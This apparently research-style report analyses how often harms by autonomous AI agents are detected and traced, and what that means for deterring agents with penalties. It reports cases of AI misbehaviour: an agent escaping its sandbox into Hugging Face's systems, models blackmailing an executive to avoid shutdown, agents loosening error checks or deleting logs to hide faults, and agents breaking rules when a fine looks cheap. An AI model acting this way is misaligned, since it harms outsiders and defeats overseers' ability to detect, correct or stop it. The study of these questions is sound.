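# Detecting and attributing harms caused by autonomous AI agents, and what this means for deterring them with penalties

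## What does it mean to deter an AI agent with a penalty?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by planning and acting with little human supervision. Most current agents consist of a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, with access to tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a company's servers. The developer is the firm that trained the model, the operator is whoever deploys and runs the agent, and the user is the person whose task it carries out. The operator and the user are often the same. Deterring an agent from an act means ensuring in advance that the act's expected drawbacks outweigh its benefits, so that the agent, or somebody who controls it, chooses otherwise. Deterrence differs from prevention, which makes the act impossible, and from compensation, which repairs the damage afterwards.

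Economists and lawyers developed the theory of deterrence for people and later applied it to companies. More recently, scholars have asked whether it also applies to software that makes its own decisions, and they disagree.

### Becker's condition

The standard account of deterrence goes back to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker. According to the National Academies' *Criminal Justice System* (2023), a review of behavioural research on crime, Becker drew on much older ideas from Beccaria and Bentham but was the first to describe the offender in purely economic terms. His offender weighs the gain from a crime against its costs and accurately estimates the chances of arrest and of prison after arrest. They commit the crime if they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of the same time and resources.

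A simple version needs three quantities. Let b be what the agent or its principal (the person it works for) gains by the harmful act, over and above the best lawful alternative. Let s be the penalty, meaning any consequence for the act that sets back the goals of the party that bears it. Let p be the probability of sanction, the chance that the act really does end in that penalty. A risk-neutral agent cares only about averages, so that a one-in-ten chance of losing 500 is exactly as bad for it as a certain loss of 50. For such an agent the harmful act is worth b − p × s on average, and it refrains when

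p × s > b.

The expected penalty is p × s, the chance of receiving the penalty times its size. Suppose the gain b is 100 and the penalty s is 500. If p is 0.1, the expected penalty is 50, so the act still yields 50 on average and the agent goes ahead. If p is 0.3, the expected penalty is 150, so the act loses 50 on average and the agent refrains. The decision changes at p = b/s, which here is 0.2.

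This condition does not include the harm to other people, h. An agent that bears none of that harm will make the same decision whether h is 10 or 10 million. The size of h matters to whoever sets the penalty, because the greater the harm, the more they should want to deter the act.

The p in the condition is the agent's own estimate, and this is where the model fits human offenders worst. Studies reviewed by the National Academies find that people who commit crimes often act on impulse and misjudge the risk of arrest, and that they may ignore changes in that risk until it passes some threshold. Vivid details can also outweigh the odds. Someone thinking of stealing a purse from a parked car is much more likely to hold back if it might contain a trackable phone, even when that is very unlikely. An AI agent may be closer to Becker's calculating offender than people are, or it may misjudge risk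 in its own ways, and only experiments can settle which.

### Harm to outsiders, and the difference between seeing it and tracing it

The harms that matter most here are external harms, which fall on people other than the agent's operator or user and which the agent's objective doesn't count. An agent can do a great deal of this harm while serving its user faithfully and giving them no reason to complain. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs an online business and discriminates unfairly on price or buys products with an egregious environmental impact.

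In a harsher example from July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, objects to the popular description of the agent as a model "going rogue". On the available evidence, it was still looking for solutions to the test it had been given. Hugging Face's losses were not part of that objective, which makes the harm external in the sense used here.

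For a penalty to follow such a harm, somebody has to notice that it occurred (detection) and trace it to the agent that caused it and, where needed, to that agent's operator (attribution). With human offenders the two often happen together, as when a witness to a theft sees the thief. With AI agents, somebody may notice a harm without being able to trace it to an agent or operator.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate this with an invented story set in 2030. A man accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his home internet. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, which consult an outside network service, call in a group of small open-source agents and coordinate with the device that runs the household's appliances. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the house has been using nearby networks without authorisation, including a defence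 contractor's. The government knows what happened to the contractor's network but not whom to penalise, because the small agents no longer exist, the outside service claims that it only passed on data, and the records show approval by an agent with a build number that nobody recognises.

After a harm is detected and attributed, someone must still prove the case and collect the penalty from a party that has something to lose. The probability of sanction p is the chance that all these steps succeed, so it can't be higher than the chance of the least likely step. Suppose investigators notice nine harms in ten but trace only one in ten of those they notice. Then p is at most 0.09, and the expected cost of the earlier example's penalty of 500 is at most 45. That is less than the gain of 100, so the penalty deters very little even though investigators notice most harms.

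### How a penalty reaches an AI agent

A penalty can reach an agent through its training, the resources it depends on, or the people responsible for it. In each case, a different party weighs p × s against b.

During training, people or other programs rate a model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that badly rated behaviour becomes rarer. A negative rating for a harmful act is a penalty only in a loose sense, because it changes what the agent tends to do without giving it a loss to weigh when it acts. DeBardeleben writes that engineers who adjust a model after an incident are applying engineering feedback, and he would not call this punishment. The effect can be strong, but it is hard to control exactly what the model learns. Arbel and colleagues compare the model to a puppy that is scolded for urinating indoors and may learn only to avoid the living room. The chance of being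 caught matters in training too, because scorers can mark down only what they notice, and a harmful shortcut they miss may even earn a good rating for finishing the task.

Taking away resources works on an agent that is already trained and running. Whatever its goal, an agent needs some mix of money, computing power, permissions and continued operation to achieve it. Arbel and colleagues call this the resource constraint thesis, and note that an AI can't run without computing power. A court or regulator could in principle fine an account that the agent controls, withdraw a licence, cut its computing budget or shut it down.

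A penalty can deter an agent that doesn't own anything. Kolt discusses an agent told to make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. Suppose the platform suspends sellers who post fake reviews. The money at stake belongs to the user, but a month's suspension would wreck the agent's chance of reaching its target, and an agent that plans competently will account for that risk for the same reason it accounts for shipping costs.

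The familiar approach is to sanction the operator or developer and leave it to them to restrict, retrain or withdraw the agent. Here b and s belong to a firm or a person, and the agent may never register that a penalty exists. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry, because people and institutions bear the consequences while another component selects the action. He worries that liability will take effect too late. It gives a firm a reason to prevent harm, but unless the firm turns that reason into controls before the agent acts, liability will mainly be discussed in the review afterwards.

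Arbel and colleagues think that penalties on people, though often useful, will leave a large gap in deterrence. Some of those people will be insolvent, beyond the reach of the courts or impossible to find. Even a careful and solvent operator cannot predict every decision an agent will make, and checking each one would cost more than the agent is worth. They imagine a legal system that could hold only Wal-Mart liable, and never the employee, when an employee went on a murderous rampage. The employee knows his own plans and can easily stop himself, so he is the obvious person to deter. I think this is the best argument for penalties on agents themselves, though it depends on whether an agent is enough like the employee to respond to them.

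### Can an AI agent be a subject of penalties at all?

Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty can deter an AI agent that neither fears it nor suffers under it as a person would, as long as the agent has a goal. They use "goal" to mean only that a system behaves, in complex and adaptive ways, so as to bring about some state of affairs. Such a system changes course when its options become better or worse ways of reaching that state. They cite the bacterium *E. coli*, which alters its path as nutrients and toxins around it shift. Today's agents already respond this way to ordinary obstacles: if a software tool is missing, they look for another, and if the hardware is slow, they move the work elsewhere. On this view, a legal penalty is one more obstacle. To deter the agent, it only has to actually set back the agent's goal, and the agent has to learn of it while operating.

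This seems right for obstacles like slow hardware, but applying it to an uncertain fine is an extrapolation. An obstacle is present and certain, while a penalty is a future event with some probability, so an agent could be good at dealing with obstacles and poor at responding to penalties. Arbel and colleagues invite sceptics to try an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but this is a demonstration, not yet a controlled test.

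*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) uses the term "Hard AI Crimes" for cases where a machine in effect commits a crime and no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability. *Hard AI Crime* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) gives the example of a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. It argues that scholars should ask whether such an agent can be deterred instead of whether it deserves blame. It concludes that the agent can be deterred, since it treats sanctions as costs and so fits economists' model of the rational offender better than people do.

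However, much depends on how the penalty enters the agent's decisions. A project outline from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law proposes building an "AI deterrence formula" into agents and reserving punishment for the human principals who fail to install one or who delegate carelessly. The designer could set p, the probability of detection, to any value in the formula, so an agent could weigh a harmful act as though discovery were certain even if the real chance were one in a hundred. This would be an attractive way around the problem of low p if designers could be relied on to do it. But the formula works only on harms that the agent recognises as harms, and the designer's reason to install it is the threat of a penalty on people, which again depends on the real p.

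Abbott and Sarch also accept that punishing AI is coherent in theory and could deter. They reject it because it would require radical legal changes, and they think modest extensions of the criminal law for people, together with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefit. Their conclusion is about criminal punishment, which involves guilt and condemnation. Suspending an agent's permissions requires neither, so one can agree with them and still think that penalties on agents are worth having.

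A more basic difficulty, according to DeBardeleben, is that most deployed systems have no durable preferences about their own future. A language model often keeps no memory between calls unless developers add it, and an agent has no career to lose and can't be imprisoned. It may predict that loosening an error check will hide a fault in a scientific simulation and still loosen it, because its deployment rewards finishing the run. Kolt similarly finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current agents pursue anything like self-interest.

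The reply is that an agent can be deterred without caring about itself, provided that it cares (in the behavioural sense) about its task. If hiding a fault would probably get the run cancelled, an agent trying to finish the run has a reason not to hide it. This answers part of the objection, but it holds only while the task is open. In the home network story, the small agents had been gone for months when the FBI arrived, so no penalty could have set back a goal they were still pursuing. If an agent is short-lived, a late penalty has to fall on an operator, a developer or some longer-lived entity that the agent serves.

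Kolt adds that much of the harm comes from incompetence. A customer-service agent that misstates a company's refund policy in an unfamiliar case isn't weighing costs against benefits. A penalty can't give the agent knowledge it lacks. At most, it can make checking or asking a human worth the delay, and only if the agent can tell when it doesn't know enough.

Kolt and DeBardeleben both warn against building in the missing interests by making agents value their own money or continued operation. An agent that values its own money has a conflict of interest with its user. An agent that values its continued operation has a reason to resist shutdown, which is one of the main ways to stop a misbehaving agent. It may also hide its defects to keep its authority.

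Arbel and colleagues answer that such tendencies arise without anyone building them in, since money and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. They note that current models have attempted blackmail in experiments to avoid shutdown. If agents will seek resources anyway, they argue, it is better for them to hold those resources where a court can see and seize them. This is a fair answer to the charge that penalties would create the interest, but a weaker one to the worry about concealment, because a penalty gives the agent a reason to hide regardless of where the interest came from.

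Concealment can stop a penalty from deterring an agent. In the earlier example, with a gain of 100, a penalty of 500 and p at 0.3, the agent refrains. If it can lower p to 0.1 by spending 20 on concealment, the harmful act yields 100, less the 20 and an expected penalty of 50, which leaves 30. The agent goes ahead, and the harm is now harder to find. Raising the penalty can restore deterrence, but it also raises the amount worth spending on concealment. DeBardeleben concludes that sanctions could deter an AI system only if they were reliable and gave it no new reason to evade control, which he calls a demanding condition.

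An AI agent can therefore be subject to penalties in the sense Becker's condition requires when it still has a goal to pursue, the penalty would set that goal back, and the agent knows this. The examples so far mostly use a probability of punishment, p, of 0.1 or 0.3, but p may be far smaller for harms that go unnoticed, surface years later or come from many agents at once. The rest of this report examines how a smaller p affects deterrence, starting with how large a penalty would have to be to compensate.

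## How large must the penalty be when few harms are traced?

In principle, a larger penalty can always make up for a smaller chance of receiving it. How much larger it must be depends on its purpose. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment* (the reprint of his 1968 paper), distinguishes a penalty that exceeds the offender's gain, which stops the offence, from one that equals the harm, which makes the punishment fit the crime. He pairs both with near-certain conviction. When conviction is unlikely, both penalties must be larger, and the difference between them can be large.

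### Stopping the act or paying for the harm

The penalty that stops the act follows directly from Becker's condition. If p × s must exceed b, then s must exceed b/p. The other benchmark leaves the gain out. It makes the agent, or whoever pays on its behalf, bear the full harm on average, so that p × s = h and

s = h/p.

*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), a survey of the theory, gives the example of a $1,000 harm with a 25% chance of detection. The right fine is $4,000, because an offender who pays it one time in four pays $1,000 per offence on average, and so will go ahead only if the gain is greater than the harm. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) applies the same reasoning to American courts, which sometimes award victims more than they lost. Polinsky and Shavell argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily do this only when the injurer had a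 significant chance of escaping liability.

The two benchmarks have different effects when an act's gain exceeds its harm. Suppose an agent collects prices from a small shop's website so quickly that the site slows down. The shop loses 50, the agent's user gains 400, and p is 0.5. A penalty of h/p is 100, an expected cost of 50, so the agent goes ahead. A penalty above b/p, which is 800, would stop it and forgo a net benefit of 350. But few people would want to let an agent steal medical records just because the thief values them highly. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (first published in 1970), doubts that society places any positive value on what an offender gets out of murder or arson. The aim for such acts is to stop them, so b/p is the relevant benchmark.

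The benchmarks also require different information. Victims can often document the harm h, while the agent and its principal know the gain b best. A regulator who doesn't know the gains of the many agents it faces is therefore safer setting the penalty at h/p, which deters every agent whose gain is smaller than the harm. A penalty just above one agent's b/p may not deter another agent that would gain more.

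### A chain of four chances

Consider an agent that runs a company's computing jobs and saves money by secretly pushing some of the work onto other firms' servers. Its operator gains 100,000 and the other firms lose 1,000,000. The probability of sanction is the product of the chances at each of the four steps:

p = P(noticed) × P(traced | noticed) × P(proved | traced) × P(collected | proved),

where the bar means "given that". With invented chances of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, p is 0.04. The penalty that makes the agent bear the full expected harm is 1,000,000/0.04, or 25,000,000. The penalty that stops the act is anything above 100,000/0.04, or 2,500,000. None of the four steps looks hopeless on its own, yet 24 acts in 25 go unpunished.

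Improving any step by a given proportion reduces both penalties equally, but the weakest step has the most room for improvement.

| Chances | p | Threshold to stop the act (b/p) | Penalty to cover the harm (h/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.04 | 2,500,000 | 25,000,000 |
| Collection certain | 0.05 | 2,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Noticing certain | 0.08 | 1,250,000 | 12,500,000 |
| Tracing certain | 0.2 | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
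| Tracing, proof and collection all certain | 0.5 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

Multiplying the chances works only if each one is conditional on the step before. Suppose a fifth of all harms leave a usable trail, and investigators notice half of all harms, including every one that leaves a trail. They can then trace 0.4 of the harms they notice, so the chance of noticing and tracing a harm is 0.5 times 0.4, or 0.2. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.2 would give 0.1, which is too low because the 0.2 already excludes the harms they don't notice.

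A penalty based on the average p can also fail to deter some harms. Suppose p is 0.07 for half of the agent's opportunities and 0.01 for the other half, so the average is still 0.04. A penalty of 2,600,000 then costs the agent 182,000 on average in the first half but only 26,000 in the second. If the agent can tell the two apart, it will refrain in the first half and act in the second. Deterring it in the second half would take a penalty above 10,000,000. Stigler, and later Polinsky and Shavell, also point out that penalising agents that did nothing weakens deterrence, because it narrows the difference in expected penalty between acting and refraining.

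### How much can the agent lose?

On the standard theory, a low chance of being fined isn't a problem in itself. Detection costs money, while a fine only transfers it. Polinsky and Shavell show that society could replace a 25% chance of a $4,000 fine with a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine, deter just as much and spend less on enforcement. If offenders are risk-neutral, society can keep saving money this way until the fine reaches the most the offender can lose.

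Even below that ceiling, a proportionally larger penalty exactly offsets a lower chance of conviction only when offenders are risk-neutral. Becker cites estimates for seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually affected offending more than the size of the punishment did. He infers that offenders like risk. If the chance of conviction falls to a tenth, a penalty ten times larger is not enough to deter such offenders as well as before.

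The ceiling matters more for AI agents. Suppose the agent in the server example works from an account of 2,000,000 that a court can seize, and nobody else can be made to pay. At p = 0.04, the largest possible expected penalty is 80,000. This is less than the gain of 100,000, so the agent goes ahead, and no penalty can meet either benchmark. Stopping the act would require p to exceed 100,000/2,000,000, or 0.05. Making the agent bear the expected harm would require p to be at least 1,000,000/2,000,000, or 0.5.

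Raising the chance of tracing from 0.2 to a little over 0.25 would be enough to meet the lower threshold. If investigators still noticed only half of all harms, meeting the higher threshold of 0.5 would require them to trace, prove and collect in every case they noticed.

Liability deters a party only up to the value of the assets that a court can seize. Lawyers call a party with too little to lose judgment-proof, and the economist Steven Shavell formalised the problem in 1986. soniafpearson's essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* illustrates this with a ten-year-old, whose behaviour may change no more at the threat of losing $10 million than $10,000. The essay adds that AI agents cannot legally hold assets today. A court therefore could not collect a fine from the agent itself unless somebody had set aside money for it.

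The obvious response is to fine the operator. Polinsky and Shavell recommend this when human agents cannot pay, because agent and principal would otherwise jointly escape part of the fine. It works less well if the operator is a shell company, which soniafpearson gives as one way an agent can have a nominal owner but nobody worth suing. A law could instead require every agent to have a certain amount of capital behind it, which would raise the maximum penalty that could be collected. But this requirement acts like a tax on all agents, honest or not, and if it is too high it may push activity to places that don't impose it.

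Penalties other than money are also limited. A platform that suspends Kolt's retail agent can at most stop it from earning the $1 million it was told to earn. Once the agent can no longer meet that target, a longer suspension takes nothing more from it, though it may still hurt the user.

When the largest possible penalty is low, one option is to penalise a dangerous act whether or not it causes harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. If the firm is penalised only after a rupture, the expected sanction must be $10 million. If it is penalised for using the tank at all, the expected sanction need be only $1 million, which the firm may be able to afford. Both figures must be divided by p to get the actual penalties. At p = 0.04 these are $250 million and $25 million, and even the smaller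 one may be too large. Penalising the act helps most when inspectors can find it more easily than they can trace the harm, for example when an operator runs an agent without keeping any record of what it does.

### When every harm carries the maximum penalty

A ceiling on penalties causes another problem when an agent can choose between a smaller and a larger harm. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Such a law removes marginal deterrence, which is the incentive to choose the lesser harm because the greater one carries a greater expected penalty.

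A low p can produce the same result unintentionally. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when a single p applies to all harms, the penalty should be h/p up to the most the offender can pay, and that maximum for all larger harms. If p is 0.04 and the offender can pay at most 2 million, the penalty reaches the maximum at a harm of 80,000, so an agent that does 80,000 of damage faces the same penalty as one that does 80 million.

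Suppose the agent in the server example could limit itself to machines that stand idle at night, which would earn its operator 60,000 and do 100,000 of damage to others. Both the smaller and the larger scheme carry the maximum penalty, so the expected penalty is 80,000 for each. On average, the operator would lose 20,000 from the smaller scheme and make 20,000 from the larger one, so the agent chooses the larger. If the regulator cuts the penalty for the smaller scheme to 500,000, its expected penalty falls to 20,000 and the operator would make 40,000 from it. The agent then switches to the smaller scheme, and the damage falls from 1,000,000 to 100,000.

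Polinsky and Shavell also note a drawback of this leniency. Some agents can carry out only the smaller scheme, and the maximum penalty would have stopped them altogether. A better remedy is to raise p for the worse harms, as when police put more effort into catching kidnappers who kill their victims. If investigators can raise p for the larger scheme to 0.06, its expected penalty becomes 120,000, and the maximum penalty stops both schemes.

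### Paying to lower the chance of capture

A larger penalty also gives the agent more reason to hide what it does. In the server example, cutting p from 0.04 to 0.02 saves the agent an average of 50,000 if the penalty is 2,500,000, but 500,000 if the penalty is 25,000,000. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) models such avoidance formally and finds that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one, because offenders spend resources on avoidance.

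Avoidance also changes the penalty needed to stop the act. If the agent can pay c to lower the probability of sanction to q, the penalty must exceed both b/p and (b − c)/q. If c is 30,000 and q is 0.02, the penalty must exceed 70,000/0.02, or 3,500,000, instead of 2,500,000. If the same 30,000 could lower the probability to 0.002, the penalty would have to exceed 35,000,000.

The gain limits spending on concealment, since it makes no sense to spend more than 100,000 to protect a gain of 100,000. That limit protects more against people, who have to forge documents and keep accomplices quiet, than against software that could delete a log at almost no cost.

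Legislators often respond to concealment by penalising it. After Enron's auditor destroyed documents during the energy company's accounting scandal, Congress widened the definition of obstruction of justice, and in 2003 the US Sentencing Commission effectively doubled the sentence for substantial obstruction. Sanchirico (2006) argues in *Detection Avoidance* that this approach undermines itself. A penalty for covering up a fraud discourages the cover-up, but it also gives those who still attempt one a reason to conceal that cover-up with a second. Penalising the second creates a reason for a third, and so on.

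He reasons that penalties alone would work only if each layer carried a heavier penalty than the one beneath it. Courts could hardly administer such a scheme because they can't reliably tell the layers apart. He recommends making concealment less productive instead. For example, if employees secretly keep copies of documents to bargain with later, their employer gains little by shredding the originals. A comparable measure for AI agents would be to store a second copy of the logs where the agent cannot reach it. A model penalized in training can learn to conceal a fault instead of avoiding it.

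Concealment also makes it harder to judge whether a penalty works. Langlais's *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* extends Malik's model and finds that harsher policies can lead to fewer arrests even as offenders commit more crimes. If a regulator raises the penalty and then sees fewer cases against AI agents, the agents may be causing less harm or hiding it better. But the maximum fine is efficient again in Langlais's model if avoidance responds more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity. We can't tell whether this holds for AI agents without knowing how easily they can hide and what makes them try.

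### When the monitors respond too

A heavier penalty can also weaken monitoring. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to the training of language models, where a penalty is a lower training reward. A solver model answers questions, and an auditor model decides whether to check the answers. The solver gains from a persuasive but wrong answer and loses reward if a check exposes it. The auditor earns reward for catching a bad answer, but loses some for every check and again if it flags a good answer by mistake.

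The auditor has no reason to check a solver that always behaves well, but the solver has no reason to behave well if the auditor never checks. In equilibrium, the auditor checks with probability b/s, where b is the solver's gain from behaving badly and s is its penalty. If the penalty becomes ten times larger, the equilibrium rate of checks falls to a tenth, so the expected penalty does not change. The solver's equilibrium rate of good behaviour depends on the auditor's rewards and costs, not on the solver's penalty.

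In practice, training may never settle at this balance, and Agarwal and colleagues propose preventing it from doing so by adjusting both models' rewards as they learn. With a small language model on programming tasks, their method reduced made-up answers by up to 52% compared with their baselines. The same problem could affect an inspectorate whose funding depends on the violations it finds, because successful deterrence would shrink its budget. An inspectorate that commits to a fixed rate of checks avoids this problem.

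A commitment to monitoring can still fail if it is too small. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator who commits to a detection technology and a firm that chooses whether to engage in harmful conduct. If the regulator catches and sanctions the firm, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign the violation so that the regulator has to detect it again. Because sanctions are capped, the game has three possible equilibria: the firm complies from the start, causes harm until the regulator recognises the violation, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

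In this model, AI monitoring can make the firm stop once caught instead of endlessly redesigning its violation, but only if the regulator invests more than a threshold amount. Below that threshold, more monitoring may produce more cases without reducing total harm, because the regulator keeps catching new versions of the same violation. Jin and colleagues call this congestion. The threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper.

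Congestion gets worse when people have to review what the monitoring system flags. Suppose there are 500 violations a week, the system flags 50 of them along with 150 innocent acts, and reviewers can examine 100 flags chosen at random. They will confirm 25 violations on average, so p is at most 0.05. If the regulator doubles the monitoring and the system flags 100 violations and 300 innocent acts, reviewers still confirm only 25. A violation is now twice as likely to be flagged, but a flagged violation is half as likely to be confirmed, so p stays the same. Halving the original number of false alarms to 75 would help more, because reviewers would then confirm 40 violations. In the model of Jin and colleagues, too, the false-alarm rate matters as much as detection intensity once review capacity runs short. Their result is theoretical, and the penalty in their model falls on a firm, but an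 operator could redesign an agent's harmful behaviour in much the same way.

### Are the required penalties impossibly large?

Stopping an act often takes a much smaller penalty than figures like 25,000,000 for a harm of 1,000,000 suggest, even when few harms are traced to an agent. A penalty within the ceiling can stop the act whenever b is less than p times the ceiling, regardless of the size of the harm. With p at 0.04 and a ceiling of 2,000,000, such a penalty can stop any act that gains less than 80,000.

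Many harmful acts by AI agents may bring very little gain. For example, an agent might loosen an error check so that a scientific simulation will finish. If a finished run is worth 500 to the operator, a penalty on the operator of just over 12,500 is enough to deter this at p = 0.04, even if the hidden fault later does millions in damage. At p = 0.001 the penalty must exceed 500,000, which is harsh for a gain of 500 but within the means of many companies.

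Since b is the gain over the best lawful alternative, a better alternative also reduces the penalty needed. If the operator in the server example could rent extra capacity cheaply enough that the secret scheme saved only 10,000, the threshold would fall from 2,500,000 to 250,000.

The penalty must be very large when the gain itself is large. If a trading agent makes 50 million by manipulating a market and has a 4% chance of being penalized (p = 0.04), deterring it requires a penalty above 1.25 billion. The penalty must also be very large when p is close to zero. At one chance in 100,000, even a gain of 500 requires a penalty above 50 million, and if p is zero, no penalty works. Making an agent bear the full cost of a serious harm often requires a very large penalty too, because that penalty is the harm divided by p (h/p), however little the agent gains.

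Small gains can also add up, because an agent can repeat an act thousands of times. Suppose each act gains 1,000 and carries a penalty of 26,000. At p = 0.04 the expected penalty is 1,040, which is large enough for a single act. But if the agent commits 3,000 such acts before any investigation concludes, it gains 3,000,000 and incurs about 120 penalties, totaling 3,120,000. A court can collect only the 2,000,000 in the agent's account. If the gains have already gone to the user, the agent and user together come out 1,000,000 ahead. An early penalty could prevent this by emptying the account, or getting the agent suspended, before the gains exceed what the agent can lose.

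## Do AI agents respond to the chance of being caught?

The calculation of the required penalty assumes that an agent weighs the expected penalty, p × s, against the benefit of breaking the rule, b. Researchers have begun to test this by stating a chance of being caught in an agent's instructions, giving it something to gain by breaking a rule, and counting how often it breaks the rule. Many agents respond to the stated chance, but some of their responses are the opposite of what Becker's calculating offender would do.

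### Stated odds of an audit

The most direct test builds on a scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). A language model plays Alex, an agent that reads all the email of a fictional company. It learns that an executive plans to have it wiped and replaced later that day, and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way for the model to protect its goal, and noted that models preferred ethical options when they had them. Since b is the gain over the best lawful alternative, removing the alternatives makes b unusually large.

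*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) tested the same three models in a scenario of this kind. It added a sentence to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) that gave the probability of an audit as 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.95. The rate of harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose. The models also discussed the probability more in their written reasoning when it was higher.

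The direction of this effect fits Becker's condition. However, if the models started near the rates that Anthropic found, even a fall of 49 points would leave blackmail in at least 30% of runs. One possible reason is that the agent, like a judgment-proof defendant, has little left to lose. Its operator is about to delete it anyway, so an audit can hardly lead to anything worse.

The study also told the models who would suffer for their behaviour. In one version the engineering team would lose their jobs, and in another the company would deactivate other copies of the agent. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but their behaviour didn't change consistently. This too fits Becker's condition, which leaves out the harm to others, h. It also suggests that penalising the people around an agent may not deter it. A model that won't hold back to save the engineers' jobs may not hold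 back to save its developer a fine, unless its task gives it a reason to care about the developer's money.

### When a fine works as a price

A purchasing agent told to keep costs down has a reason to break a rule that favours more expensive suppliers. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models in the role of Penny, a company's purchasing assistant instructed to be cost-conscious. An employee asks Penny which of five suppliers to use for printer toner. The cheapest charges $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charges $5,200 and takes five days longer to deliver. A note from the legal department tells Penny about a state regulation that favours certified suppliers. Without such a note, the models chose a certified supplier in at most 8% of trials.

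In this experiment b is the $2,400 saved by using the uncertified supplier, and s is a fine on the company, which is the agent's operator. Some versions of the note mentioned no fine. The others paired a fine with a chance of being flagged in an audit, which Penny saw only in words. Okamoto and colleagues assigned rough probabilities to the words for their own analysis:

- a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely but possible" audit (about 0.2), for an expected fine of $480
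- a $4,800 fine with a "possible" audit (about 0.5), for an expected fine of $2,400
- a $7,200 fine with a "likely" audit (about 0.8), for an expected fine of $5,760

Under Becker's condition, an agent that considers only money should break the rule when there is no fine or a small one, be indifferent at the medium fine, and obey at the large one. The small fine shouldn't deter such an agent at any probability of being caught below 1, because it is no larger than what the agent saves by breaking the rule.

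The note also came in three wordings. One commanded the use of certified suppliers, one merely reported that the regulation existed, and one added that following it wasn't mandatory. These are some of the percentages of trials in which the models chose a certified supplier:

| Model and wording | No fine | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, command | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
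| Gemini 3 Flash, command | 100 | 34 | 86 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, report | 40 | 10 | 66 | 86 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, report | 60 | 8 | 83 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, not mandatory | 0 | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, not mandatory | 4 | 2 | 12 | 18 |

Compliance rose from the small fine to the large one, as Becker would expect, but the no-fine results in the first column don't fit his prediction. When the note gave a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models obeyed in every trial. Adding the small fine cut Gemini's compliance from 100% to 34%, even though it raised the stated expected penalty.

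Okamoto and colleagues explain this with a well-known finding from Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000). When day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, because they treated the fine as the price of extra time. Penny likewise treats a fine as a price. Penny rules out uncertified suppliers when given a bare command, but considers them again when the rule carries a fine. The cheapest then costs $2,800 plus an expected fine of $480, or $3,280. That is still well below the certified supplier's $5,200, so Penny recommends it. With the large fine, the total rises to $8,560, and Penny recommends the certified supplier instead.

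The other wordings support this explanation. When the note only reported the regulation, the small fine lowered compliance in nine of the twelve models. When the note said that compliance wasn't mandatory, the same fine raised it in ten, though very slightly in some. A small fine seems to weaken an existing obligation but act as a modest deterrent when compliance is optional.

Another explanation would be consistent with Becker's condition. An agent told about the small fine also learns that audits are unlikely. If it knew only that the law requires something, it might assume far worse consequences, so learning the truth would lower its estimate of p × s. Models do seem to infer penalties that their instructions leave out. *Law in Silico* (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B to simulate people in several countries, and simulated crime fell as the perceived punishment became more severe. In one country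 where the law was lenient towards prostitution, the model behaved the same whether its instructions set the punishment level at zero or left punishment out, apparently because it had inferred the leniency from the description of the society.

Changing the payment's name but not its amount helps to separate the two explanations. With the medium fine, Gemini chose a certified supplier in 64% of trials when the note used the word "fine" and in 28% when it used "charge". This favours the price explanation. But "surcharge", which sounds at least as commercial, gave 60%, and each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so the test doesn't settle which explanation is right. The experiment also can't show whether the models responded to the chance of an audit (p) or the size of the fine (s), because the two always rose together.

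Under a command, five of the twelve models obeyed in every trial whatever the fine, so the effect is also less general than Okamoto and colleagues suggest when they write that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models. For models like Gemini, they recommend leaving the size of the penalty out of the system prompt. This is a problem for deterrence, which requires the agent to know that a penalty exists. A regulator can avoid the problem by setting a large enough fine, but if p is low, the fine may have to be very large.

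### Orders, deadlines and other people's fines

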